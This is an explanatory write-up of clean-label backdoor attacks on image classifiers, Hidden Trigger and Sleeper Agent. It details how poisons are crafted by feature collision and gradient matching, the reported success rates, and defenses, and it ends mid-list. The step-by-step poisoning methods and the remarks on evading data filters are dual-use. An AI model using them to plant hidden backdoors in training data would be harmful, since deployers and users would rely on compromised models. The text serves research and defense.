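# Clean-label backdoors with hidden triggers: the Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent attacks on image classifiers

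## Backdoors without a visible trigger: the 2020 Hidden Trigger attack

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and learns to do so from training images labeled with the right answer. A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model works as its owner expects on every other input, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant it through the training data. Developers often scrape images from the web without checking every one, so an attacker can slip in altered images, called poisons, that influence what the model learns. Most backdoor attacks put the trigger in the poisons. The Hidden Trigger attack of 2020 and Sleeper Agent of 2022 instead use correctly labeled poisons that contain no copy of the trigger, not even a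 faint one.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe the simplest backdoor in *BadNets*, and later work uses it as a baseline. They pasted a small image, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, on photographs of American stop signs, changed the labels to "speed limit" and trained a sign detector on a mix of these and clean images. The detector misread about 90% of stop signs with the square. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. Stop signs are the source class, whose patched images the attacker wants misread, and speed-limit signs are the target class. The attack success rate is the share of patched source-class test images that the model assigns to the target class. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this rate and accuracy on clean images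 are the standard measures in the field.

A weakness of BadNets is that anyone who checks the training data can see that a stop sign labeled "speed limit" is wrong. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 mislabeled poisons among 50,000 images and used a simple classifier to rank the images by how badly they fitted their labels. About 20 of the poisons were among the worst 300.

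One of the three ways attackers can conceal their work is to keep the labels correct, which makes the attack clean-label, but leave the patch visible. When Turner and colleagues pasted a patch on birds labeled "bird", the model could recognize the birds by their own features, so training did little to make it rely on the patch. Even with a quarter of the target class patched, the attack passed 50% success for only one class of ten. They therefore distorted the poisons slightly before adding the patch, which made the birds harder to recognize and the patch the easier cue. With 75 of these distorted poisons, the attack passed 50% for half the classes.

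An attacker can also make the trigger faint. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a pattern weakly into relabeled training images and showed it at greater strength at test time. Faint triggers also work well with correct labels. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, added a barely visible checkerboard to 20 correctly labeled images out of 50,000 and reached 95.72% success. But every poisoned image still contains the same pattern, which a defender could find.

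The remaining option is to keep the trigger out of the training data altogether. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) showed that a model can still acquire a backdoor.

### How the attack makes its poisons

The victim in this attack downloads a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, rather than training one from scratch (from random initial weights). The victim then gathers pictures of interest from the web and fine-tunes the network on them. In the simplest case, fine-tuning changes only the last layer and leaves the others frozen. The attacker controls a limited number of the gathered pictures (the poison budget) but does not control the training. The attacker has the same downloaded network and can compute the output of its frozen layers for any picture. In attacks where the victim's network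 is unknown, the attacker has to use their own model, called a surrogate, instead.

Those frozen layers turn each picture into a long list of numbers, its features. The last layer only draws a flat boundary through the space of features, with one class on each side. So an attacker who can choose a training image's features has some control over where the boundary goes.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, had already exploited this with feature collision. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until its features nearly matched those of one particular picture of a fish, though it still looked like a dog to a human. They then added it to the training set with the label "dog". To classify it correctly, the model had to rotate its decision boundary, by 23 degrees on average, and as a result it classified the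 fish as a dog too. One poisoned image was enough in each of the 1,099 trials. The attacker's task was easy because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image. The attack also had no trigger and changed the classification of only one picture, which the attacker had to know in advance.

Saha and colleagues replaced that one picture with a whole class of pictures bearing a patch. Take a source image s and paste the trigger on it to get the patched source image s̃. Take an image t from the target class. The poison z is then the solution to

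minimize ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

where f gives the features. The quantity to minimize is the squared distance between the features of the poison and those of the patched source image. The condition on the right keeps every pixel value of the poison within a perturbation bound, epsilon, of the target-class image. Epsilon is usually 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel with the value 120 may move between 104 and 136. Each such change is small. But a color image of the size used here has about 150,000 values, and when the attacker coordinates the changes to all of them the features can move a long way. The result still looks like a picture of the target class and deserves its label, while its features resemble those of a source image with the trigger on it.

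Solved once, the problem yields a poison tied to one source image with the patch in one spot. The attacker wants the trigger to work anywhere on pictures that did not exist when the poisons were made, and for that the method builds a batch of poisons together:

1. Pick 100 images from the target class. These are the starting poisons.
2. Pick 100 source images at random and paste the trigger on each at a random position.
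3. Match each poison with the patched source image nearest to it in feature space, using no image twice.
4. Move each poison a small step toward the features of its partner, then push any pixel that has left the epsilon range back to the edge of it. This is projected gradient descent.
5. Go back to step 2 with fresh source images and fresh positions, for 5,000 rounds.

The fresh draws move the poisons toward the full set of patched source images instead of toward a few of them. The one-to-one matching also helps, since without it many poisons could move toward the same few patched images. Saha and colleagues used a greedy matching rule, which is faster than the exact algorithm and gives each poison in turn the nearest image still free. A batch of 100 took about five minutes on one graphics card. They made 400 poisons and kept the 100 that had come closest to their matched images.

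### Why the trigger works without appearing in training

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the network reduced every picture to a single feature. Clean source images have a value of −2 and target images have a value of +2. Source images with the patch have a value of −1, because the patch shifts the feature slightly without changing the picture's main subject. A classifier trained on clean data would put its boundary midway between the classes, at 0, so it would still classify the patched source images correctly.

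If the attacker now adds poisons at −1 with the label "target", the boundary has to move to somewhere between −2 and −1, say −1.5, to classify them correctly. Clean source images at −2 and clean target images at +2 stay on their correct sides, so accuracy on clean images does not drop. The patched source images at −1 are now classified as target, although the training data contained no patched images.

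Real image features are less neatly separated. Saha and colleagues plotted one pair of ImageNet classes before and after the attack. The decision boundary shifts as intended, but only some of the patched images cross it. Each group of points is widely spread, and a boundary that put every patched image in the target class would probably misclassify some clean source images too.

### Results with two classes

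The main experiment used ten randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet classes, such as unicycle and partridge. For each pair, Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, a 2012 network, to tell the two classes apart. From each class, they took separate sets of 200 images for making poisons, 800 for training and 100 for testing. The trigger was a random colored patch of 30 by 30 pixels, which covered less than 2% of a 224 by 224 image. They added 100 poisons to the 800 clean training images of the target class. To test the attack, they pasted the patch at ten random positions on each source image.

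A model trained on clean data classified 98.7% of the patched source images correctly, so the patch by itself has almost no effect. After poisoning, accuracy on these images fell to 43.7%. Because there are only two classes, every misclassified source image lands in the target class, so the attack's success rate was about 56%. It varied across class pairs, with a reported spread of 15 points either way. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 98.2%, about one point below the clean model's, so a victim who checked only that number would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

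Success in slightly more than half of attempts is a modest backdoor. More poisons improve it, and they do so at nearly the same rate as in BadNets, which Saha and colleagues ran in the same setting for comparison:

| Poisons beside 800 clean target images | Patched accuracy, Hidden Trigger | Patched accuracy, BadNets | Clean accuracy, Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 55.5% | 98.8% |
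| 100 | 43.7% | 42.4% | 98.2% |
| 200 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 97.6% |
| 400 | 21.4% | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Lower patched accuracy means a stronger attack. In these results, hiding the trigger and keeping the labels correct weakened the attack very little. Most of the poisons also got past the one statistical filter that Saha and colleagues tried.

The comparison somewhat favors the Hidden Trigger attack, however. When Gu and colleagues trained their sign detector on poisoned data, it developed neurons that responded only to the trigger. A network with all but its last layer frozen cannot develop such neurons. This puts BadNets at a disadvantage, and the near-tie may not hold for victims who retrain more of the network. More broadly, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks generally need more poisons than attacks with false labels and succeed less often.

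Patch size had a large effect on patched accuracy, which was 63.0% with patches 15 pixels a side and 11.8% with patches 60 pixels a side. A 60-pixel patch can cover the object itself, however, so the backdoor may not account for the whole drop. Epsilon mattered much less in these tests. Halving it to 8 raised patched accuracy only from 43.7% to 46.0%, and doubling it to 32 lowered patched accuracy to 42.2%. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found the attack more sensitive to epsilon. It compared several poisoning attacks under common conditions, and all of them, including Hidden Trigger, were weaker at an epsilon of 8.

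The choice of classes made little difference. Patched accuracy was 41.9% for pairs of dog breeds, which one might expect to be easier to confuse. It fell to 18.2% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, but the conditions there favored the attacker. The attack used 800 poisons alongside 1,500 clean target images, and the patch was always in the same corner and covered about 6% of the picture.

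### More classes, other networks, more retraining

Few real classifiers choose between only two classes, and Saha and colleagues also tested the attack on 20 ImageNet classes, using 400 poisons. When the trigger only had to work on images from one source class, the success rate was 69.3%. The two-class test gave about 79% with the same number of poisons and 56% with 100. When the trigger had to work on images from any class, success dropped to 30.7%, against 5% by chance. Patched images from 19 different classes are scattered across the feature space, and a few hundred poisons cannot lie close to all of them.

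With all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a single source class, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with 400 poisoned images and 63.4% of the time with 1,000. Those 1,000 images are less than 0.1% of the whole training set, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images. An attacker would therefore have to supply nearly as many pictures of the target class as the victim had already collected.

The attack's success also depends on the network, in ways that are hard to predict, so a success rate means little unless the network is named. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the Hidden Trigger paper, repeated the 1,000-class test with 600 poisons on newer designs, again retraining only the last layer. The attack succeeded 34.8% of the time on ResNet-50 and 55% on VGG16, both convolutional networks like AlexNet. Among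 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, success ranged from 38.4% on PatchConv to 83.9% on CaiT. On ViT-Base, the only network where the paper compared the two attacks, BadNets succeeded 69.6% of the time and the Hidden Trigger attack 61.4%. In CIFAR-10 tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the Hidden Trigger attack succeeded 69% of the time in a close copy of its original setting, but as little as 18% of the time once they replaced the small AlexNet with a ResNet-18.

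The attack weakens most when the victim retrains more of the network. To test this, Saha and colleagues made the features of their poisons match those of patched source images at an earlier layer, the last convolutional one, which stayed frozen throughout. Accuracy on patched images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the final layer and 64.6% when the victim retrained the final three layers from random weights, so the attack's success rate fell from about 50% to about 35%. Clean accuracy was above 98% in both cases.

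The reason is that three trainable layers can build new features out of the frozen ones and use them to separate a poison from the patched source images right beside it. A single layer can only move a flat boundary, which can hardly take in the poison without also taking in those images. Shafahi and colleagues had observed the extreme case in their own attack, on a small AlexNet with every layer trainable. The boundary barely moved, and the early layers instead adjusted until the poison's features were back among those of its own class. Good training should do this, since the poison's label is correct and only a flaw in the old features had misplaced it.

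Shafahi and colleagues partly got around this by making 50 poisons and overlaying each with a faint copy, at 30% opacity, of the image they wanted misclassified, which raised the success rate to about 60%. An attacker who wants a hidden trigger can't use this method, because it would put a faint trigger back into the data. The Hidden Trigger attack also needs features that stay fixed while the victim trains. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that it is ineffective on networks trained from scratch, where all the features change during training.

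## Sleeper Agent: matching gradients to poison networks trained from scratch

A change of network cut the Hidden Trigger attack's success from 69% to 18% in the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, and other changes hurt it even more. The rate was 11% when the network's earlier training had included random crops and flips, which are routine, and 2% when the attacker made the poisons on one kind of network and the victim used another. When the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons among the 50,000 images, the reported average over three networks was 2.67%. (The separate figures of 0%, 4% and 1% average 1.67%, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.)

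The from-scratch test was stricter than the one that gave 69%, with an epsilon of 8 instead of 16 and a patch 5 pixels wide instead of 8. But Souri and colleagues ran a similar test at an epsilon of 16, and the Hidden Trigger attack still averaged only 4.09%, so the stricter settings don't explain its failure. Sleeper Agent, their own attack, averaged 80.47% on the same pairs of classes. Micah Goldblum and Tom Goldstein co-wrote both the benchmark and Sleeper Agent, which means much of the evidence against the older attack comes from people who also published its replacement.

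### A problem on two levels

The attacker has to choose small changes to some training images so that a model trained on them later will misread patched images. Write F for the network, θ for its weights, p for the patch and δᵢ for the change to training image xᵢ, whose correct label is yᵢ. The loss L is a number that is large when the network gives a label a low probability. The attacker's problem is then to

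minimize over δ: the average of L(F(x + p; θ(δ)), target) over source images x

where θ(δ) minimizes the sum of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the training set.

Every δᵢ must stay within epsilon, and all but a few must be zero. The second line is the victim's ordinary training, which makes the problem hard because the attacker's choice affects the first line only through the weights that training produces.

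To improve a poison directly, the attacker would need to know how changing a pixel alters the final weights. In the CIFAR-10 tests, training takes about 31,000 steps, each dependent on the one before, and tracing a pixel's effect through all of them takes too much computation. An earlier method, MetaPoison, traced the effect through only a couple of steps at a time, but did so for each of 24 models. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) report in *Witches' Brew* that this takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes through the training data. They estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days on one graphics card to poison ImageNet. Their own substitute for this tracing took less than four hours.

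### Matching gradients

At each training step, the program computes the gradient of the network's loss, which has one number per weight and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction.

If the attacker could add patched source images to the training set with the false label "target", their gradient would push the network straight toward the backdoor. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but can look for correctly labeled poisons whose gradient points the same way. Call the poisons' gradient g and the attacker's desired gradient h. The attacker adjusts the poisons to minimize

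A = 1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a network has only two weights, the gradient of the attacker's loss is (3, 4), and the poisons' gradient is (4, 3). Both gradients have length 5 and their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. When the victim takes a training step of size 0.01 on the poisons, the weights move by (−0.04, −0.03), and the attacker's loss falls by about 3×0.04 + 4×0.03 = 0.24. Training the network to classify the poisons correctly therefore also builds the backdoor. If the poisons' gradient were (4, −3) instead, the cosine would be 0, and a step of the same size would leave the attacker's loss almost unchanged.

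The method matches the directions of gradients instead of their exact values because a gradient's length varies greatly during training. Geiping and colleagues also proved that if the victim's training gradient keeps pointing at least partly in the desired direction, and the steps are small enough, every step lowers the attacker's loss. This condition is hard to meet because it concerns the gradient of the whole training set, of which the attacker controls perhaps 1%, and must hold throughout a training run that starts from weights the attacker has never seen. The attacker optimizes the match at only one set of weights. Still, when Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment on a ResNet-18, it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data. It turned negative on clean data, which means that ordinary training worked against the attacker.

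*Witches' Brew* used gradient matching to make a network misclassify one particular image, with no trigger. It succeeded 90% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. When Geiping and colleagues replaced gradient matching with feature collision and kept the rest of the procedure, the attack succeeded 1.25% of the time. Feature collision works on the output of one layer, whereas the gradient covers the weights of every layer, including those that fine-tuning would have left frozen.

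### From one image to a whole class

Attacks of this kind often fail when the attacker wants more than one image misclassified. A backdoor has to work on every patched image of the source class. Souri and colleagues therefore computed the desired gradient from many source-class training images, each with the patch on it and the label "target", and averaged the result. The full procedure on CIFAR-10 is:

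1. Train a surrogate network on the clean training set.
2. Choose the target-class images that produce the largest gradients in the surrogate. These become the poisons.
3. Start from random perturbations and adjust them to reduce A, keeping every pixel within epsilon.
4. After every 50 adjustments, retrain the surrogate on the training set with the current poisons in it.
5. Stop after 250 adjustments, which allows for four retrainings.

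While adjusting the poisons, the program also crops and flips them at random, as the victim's training program will. Geiping and colleagues had shown the need for this in a CIFAR-10 test. Poisons made without random cropping and flipping succeeded every time against a victim who didn't crop and flip images, but only 32.5% of the time against one who did. Poisons made with it succeeded 91.25% of the time against the victim who did.

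The choice of images matters because the cosine does not depend on the gradient's length. In the example above, a poison gradient of (0.04, 0.03) also has a cosine of 0.96, but a training step on it lowers the attacker's loss by only 0.0024. An image that the network already classifies confidently has a small gradient, so changing the gradient's direction does little to lower the attacker's loss.

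Retraining the surrogate corrects a mismatch between it and the victim. The surrogate is first trained only on clean data, but the victim will also train on the poisons, so its weights will change differently. The gradients of poisons fitted to the clean surrogate may therefore stop matching once the victim starts learning from them.

Souri and colleagues tested each addition on a ResNet-18 with 500 poisons. Gradient matching alone succeeded 33.95% of the time. Retraining raised this to 59.42%, selection to 63.49%, and the two together to 85.27%. The gap between retraining and selection is within the margin of error, so it's unclear which helps more. Four retrainings did clearly better than two, but eight added only about one point. Moving the patch around while making the poisons also helped. With the patch fixed in one corner and no retraining or selection, the attack succeeded 19.25% of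 the time.

Selection and retraining both require the attacker to know a lot about the data. Souri and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network or training settings, but their surrogate trains on the victim's entire training set. That is realistic for a public dataset but much less so for a private one. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who supplies the images of one class and sees nothing else. This attacker runs the images through a publicly available network and picks the ones whose features lie farthest from the rest. On one CIFAR-10 class, this distance correlated moderately (0.50) with a measure of difficulty that needs a surrogate trained on all the classes. They also confirmed that poisoning harder images makes a clean-label attack stronger. But they put the trigger in the poisons, so their method would replace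 only the selection step in Sleeper Agent. An attacker would still need source-class images to compute the desired gradient.

### Results on CIFAR-10

With 500 poisons, an epsilon of 16 and a patch covering 6.25% of the picture, Sleeper Agent succeeded 85.27% of the time on ResNet-18, 72.92% on MobileNetV2 and 75.15% on VGG11. Attacker and victim used the same type of network but different random starting weights. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.3 points at most. For ResNet-18, Souri and colleagues also varied the number of poisons and epsilon separately:

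| Poisons (epsilon 16) | Success rate | Epsilon (500 poisons) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.71% | 8 | 37.32% |
| 100 | 49.76% | 10 | 55.75% |
| 250 | 72.48% | 12 | 63.31% |
| 400 | 81.44% | 14 | 78.03% |
| 500 | 85.27% | 16 | 85.27% |

Halving epsilon to 8 barely weakened the Hidden Trigger attack in Saha and colleagues' tests, but it cuts Sleeper Agent's success rate by more than half. An attacker who wants poisons that are hard to spot on close inspection will therefore succeed much less often against a network trained from scratch.

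Individual runs also varied widely around these averages. In one experiment, Souri and colleagues ran the attack 24 times, each time with a new random patch and a new pair of classes. The mean was 82.05% with a standard error of 5.80 points, which implies that single runs typically differed from the mean by nearly 30 points. They report that most runs in the main setting exceeded 95%, so a few must have gone badly to bring the average down to 85%. One reason they give is that in some classes the object fills the picture and outweighs the patch. An attacker who needs a particular pair of classes may therefore do much worse than the average.

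Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 worked only about 30% of the time on MobileNetV2 and VGG11. Poisons made on several networks at once did better, averaging between 54% and 58% success when the surrogates left out the victim's type of network and 73% when they included it. The best result against a type left out of the surrogates was 70.30%, on ResNet-18, but two of the four surrogates in that test were ResNet-34s, a deeper version of the same design.

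Sleeper Agent's poisons don't have to come from the target class. When they were drawn from all ten classes, the attack succeeded 41.90% of the time with a 1% poison budget and 66.51% with 3%. The Hidden Trigger attack has no equivalent option, because its poisons must carry the target label.

### ImageNet

On the full ImageNet, with two retrainings, the attack succeeded 44% of the time on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2, where chance is 0.1%. Without retraining, it succeeded 22% of the time on ResNet-18. The success rate was 28% when epsilon was halved to 8, and 27% when the number of poisons was halved.

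The ImageNet budget was 0.05% of the training set, or about 500 images, which is more than a third of the target class. Schwarzschild and colleagues examined how much of a class an attacker could plausibly supply. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. By that standard, one popular website could supply the CIFAR-10 budget, which is 10% of the target class, but not the ImageNet budget. An attacker could still post images under many names or on many sites.

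The poisoned ImageNet models were also less accurate on clean images, by 1.9 points on ResNet-18 and 3.3 on MobileNetV2, but poisoning may not account for the whole drop. Souri and colleagues started from downloaded models, and they report a margin of error for the poisoned models but not for the clean ones. The clean accuracies are therefore probably those of the downloaded models, which other people trained with different settings. A fair comparison would train a clean network the same way as the poisoned one.

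### A re-test by the designers of a rival attack

Yang and colleagues included Sleeper Agent among the attacks they compared with their Checkerboard. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 it succeeded 61.3% of the time, 24 points below the original figure for ResNet-18. In their main comparison, which used fewer poisons, it did much worse:

| Dataset | Poisons | Share of target class | Epsilon | Sleeper Agent | Checkerboard |
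|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 10 | 0.7% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 10 | 1.0% | 96.4% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.04% | 10 | 36.1% | 100% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 520 | 40% | 16 | 0% | 83.8% |

Most of this is compatible with the original results. Souri and colleagues got only 24.71% with 50 poisons at an epsilon of 16, so a rate near zero with 20 poisons at an epsilon of 10 is unsurprising. The 61.3% is unsurprising too, because single runs vary a lot, and Yang and colleagues tested one fixed pair of classes while Souri and colleagues averaged over random pairs.

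The 0% on ImageNet classes is harder to explain. The network was again a ResNet-18, epsilon was the same, and the 520 poisons made up a larger share of a smaller dataset. These conditions look more favorable than those under which Souri and colleagues reported 44%. The class pair may have been unfavorable, or the different training settings may have mattered. Yang and colleagues were also promoting their own attack and had little reason to tune Sleeper Agent, although they did give it a surrogate of the same type as the victim. One failed class pair doesn't refute the 44%, but no outside test in this comparison reproduces it.

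Checkerboard's large lead is weak evidence about hidden triggers. Its faint trigger is in every poison, so the network can learn it directly, whereas Sleeper Agent has to teach a response to a patch that the network never sees in training. Yang and colleagues list Sleeper Agent separately from the attacks they consider directly comparable, since it targets one source class while theirs works on any image.

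### Real objects as triggers

In 2026, Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, used ordinary objects as triggers instead of a digitally pasted patch, which is of little use for fooling a camera. They photographed cats with a tennis ball or a phone, and volunteers wearing sunglasses or a fake beard. Then they perturbed images of the target class, such as koalas, so that the gradient of these images matched the gradient of the cat-and-ball photographs when labelled "koala". The koala pictures contained no ball. The victim fine-tuned all the layers of a pretrained network, which is easier for the attacker than training from scratch but harder than retraining only the last layer.

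With about 30 poisons, Sleeper Agent caused networks to misclassify 62.9% of the tennis-ball photographs and 51.1% of the phone photographs. An improved version, whose changes include fitting the poisons to several stages of the surrogate's training, reached 74.2% and 65.5%. The Hidden Trigger attack reached 1.1% and 0.1%. This comparison usefully supports the benchmark's verdict because it comes from a different group, although that group also had a new attack to promote.

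The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because Dao and colleagues made the poisons with half of the trigger photographs and then tested on all of them, including that half. They also used only one pair of classes per object. The attack barely transferred between network designs. Poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 81.5% of the time on another ResNet-18 and less than 1% of the time on three other designs. When the attacker used all four designs as surrogates, success rose to between 87% and 94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth, a small vision transformer. However, these surrogates always included the victim's design.

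The experiment also complicates the idea of a hidden trigger. When Dao and colleagues enlarged the perturbations, they could make out the shape of sunglasses in some poisons and of tennis balls in others, although the attacker had pasted neither into the images. Geiping and colleagues had noted the reason for this in their single-image attack, where the best possible poison, with no limit on the perturbations, is a copy of the image the attacker wants misread. By the same logic, a backdoor attacker's ideal poison would be a source image with the trigger on it. Epsilon rules that out, but the optimization can still add as much of the trigger as the limit allows.

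## What defenses achieve, and at what cost

A defender can filter the data before training, change the training, inspect or repair the finished model, or screen the images that users submit to it. Researchers designed most of the well-known defenses to counter attacks like BadNets, where every poison contains the same patch. That shared patch leaves traces in the features, in how fast the model learns the poisons, and in the finished model. Hidden-trigger poisons share no patch, so their traces should be fainter.

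Souri and colleagues tried nine defenses against Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18, with these results:

| Defense | What it does | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.27% | 92.31% |
| Spectral signatures | Removes training images with outlying features | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | Groups images by their features, removes suspect groups | 15.17% | 72.38% |
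| Differentially private training | Limits the influence of each image | 13.14% | 70.00% |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two images | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on deliberately perturbed images | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 5 unlearning epochs | Makes the network unlearn suspect images | 70.72% | 87.53% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 20 unlearning epochs | As above | 59.51% | 64.55% |
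| Neuron pruning, threshold 0.05 | Disables suspect neurons | 51.03% | 80.05% |
| Neuron pruning, threshold 0.10 | As above | 27.87% | 71.75% |
| Neural Cleanse | Searches the model for a trigger | 85.27% (nothing detected) | 92.31% |
| STRIP | Rejects suspect inputs | 62.68% | 92.23% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data.

### Filtering the training data

The spectral signatures filter works on one class at a time. It takes the features f(x) of every image with that label, subtracts their average μ, and finds the direction v along which the features vary most. Each image then gets the score

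((f(x) − μ) · v)²

and the filter removes the images with the highest scores. Suppose a hundred patched stop signs carry the label "speed limit". The difference between stop signs and real speed-limit signs will probably be the largest variation in the class, so the stop signs get high scores. Clean-label poisons are pictures of the right class. The largest variation among them and their neighbors may be something natural, such as the background.

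Saha and colleagues tested this filter on the Hidden Trigger attack and made the task easier by specifying which class contained the poisons. For each of ten class pairs, the filter removed 135 images from a set of 900 that included 100 poisons. It removed no poisons in eight pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Removing images at random would have caught about 15 poisons per pair, or 150 in total, compared with the filter's 63. In most pairs, the poisons lay closer to the middle of the class than clean images did, at least along the direction that the filter measures. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to how little the features of the poisons and the clean target images separate.

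The same filter did better against Sleeper Agent. Souri and colleagues trained a network on the poisoned data, used its features to filter the data, and trained a second network from scratch on the rest. The attack's success rate fell from 85% to 37%. This may be because Sleeper Agent selects the target-class images with the largest gradients. These images are likely to be unusual, so a filter that removes unusual images would catch some of them even without alterations. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

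Spectral signatures removes a preset number of images. Activation clustering, which groups images by the activity they cause inside the network, has no such limit. It cut the attack's success rate to 15%, but accuracy fell by 20 points, which suggests that it also removed much of the clean data.

### Changing how the network trains

Differentially private training shortens any image's gradient that exceeds a set length and adds random noise to the total, so that no single image can change the network much. This defense doesn't rely on a visible trigger, and it limits the large gradients that Sleeper Agent depends on. It reduced the attack's success rate to 13%. But the noise also interferes with ordinary learning, and the network misclassified 30% of clean images, compared with about 8% without the defense.

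The gentler changes reduced the attack's success less. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and of their labels. The attack's success rate under mixup was 69.75%, with a standard error of almost 11 points, so mixup may have had no effect. Adversarial training perturbs each image in the way that most increases the loss, which teaches the network to ignore small changes. Souri and colleagues limited these perturbations to 4 on the 255-point scale, a quarter of what the poisons were allowed, and the attack kept more than half of its effectiveness. A larger limit might have weakened the attack more, but would probably have reduced accuracy further.

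Networks usually learn visible-trigger poisons early because the patch is an easy cue. Anti-backdoor learning therefore sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest and later trains the network to get them wrong. Sleeper Agent's poisons contain no easy cue, and its selection step favors images that are hard for the network to classify, so the defense probably sets aside the wrong images. Consistent with this, 20 epochs of unlearning lowered accuracy by 28 points, and the attack still worked 60% of the time.

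### Inspecting the model and screening its inputs

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images of other classes to that class. A class that needs an abnormally small patch is suspect. Souri and colleagues used Neural Cleanse only as a detector, and the backdoored class never passed the usual cutoff, so its figures in the table are the same as those without a defense. This may be because Sleeper Agent's patch has to work on only one source class, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on all the other classes.

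Adversarial neuron pruning disables the neurons that most easily cause errors when their weights are perturbed, with a threshold controlling how many. This suits a network like the BadNets sign detector, which had neurons that responded only to the trigger. Against Sleeper Agent, pruning reduced accuracy along with attack success, which suggests that the backdoor uses neurons the network also needs for ordinary images. At the highest threshold, 0.20, the attack succeeded only 3% of the time, but clean accuracy was 17% on a ten-class task, so the network was barely usable.

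STRIP screens images while the model is in use, blending each one with several others and checking how much the prediction changes. A strong visible trigger forces the target class whatever the blend, so STRIP rejects images whose predictions are suspiciously stable. Blending probably weakens Sleeper Agent's trigger, because it dilutes the source-class features the trigger was made to work with. Souri and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the patched image passed the screen and the model then misclassified it. By that measure, STRIP stopped roughly a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The accuracy figure apparently leaves out clean images that STRIP wrongly rejected.

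### Whether the protection is worth the price

Souri and colleagues conclude that the defenses either fail to stop the attack reliably or reduce accuracy so much that practitioners wouldn't want them. This conclusion is fair for activation clustering, differentially private training, neuron pruning and anti-backdoor learning. It is less fair for spectral signatures, which more than halved the attack's success rate while lowering accuracy by 2.4 points.

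The 2.4-point drop in accuracy raises the share of clean images that the network gets wrong from 7.7% to 10.1%, an increase of nearly a third. A developer who can't tell which datasets contain poisons would have to accept this increase for every model, and the trigger would still work more than a third of the time on a poisoned one. That may be acceptable for a photo-sorting app, but the defense is not enough where one successful attack would do serious harm.

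These tests cover one dataset of small images and one network design, so the results could differ on others. They probably overstate how well the defenses work, because Souri and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to any of them. An attacker who expected spectral signatures could add a penalty for poisons whose features are too far from the class average.

The victim's ordinary training settings may matter as much as any of these defenses. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) proposes splitting the training data into groups so that learning one doesn't help with the others, which should separate poisons from clean images. Before testing this on Sleeper Agent, the researchers trained undefended ResNet-32 networks on the poisoned data. The attack succeeded 49.1% of the time with the attacker's training settings and 4.5% with the researchers' own.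 (The paper gives the first figure a standard error of 38.3 points over 24 runs, which is impossible for a percentage, so it must be the standard deviation.) They report that their defense also works under the attacker's settings. The 4.5% result casts doubt on whether Sleeper Agent works as widely as its original results suggest, but a victim can't count on a rate that low without knowing which settings the attacker prepared for.

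### Defenses aimed at the poisons' gradients

Two later defenses ignore the trigger and exploit side effects of gradient matching. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, observed that few poisons can closely match the attacker's desired gradient while staying within epsilon. In the single-image attack from *Witches' Brew*, they found that only 8% of the poisons were responsible for its success. During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of their own class. Each takes a different path, so they also become isolated from one another.

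Their defense, EPIC, removes isolated images as training goes on:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period.
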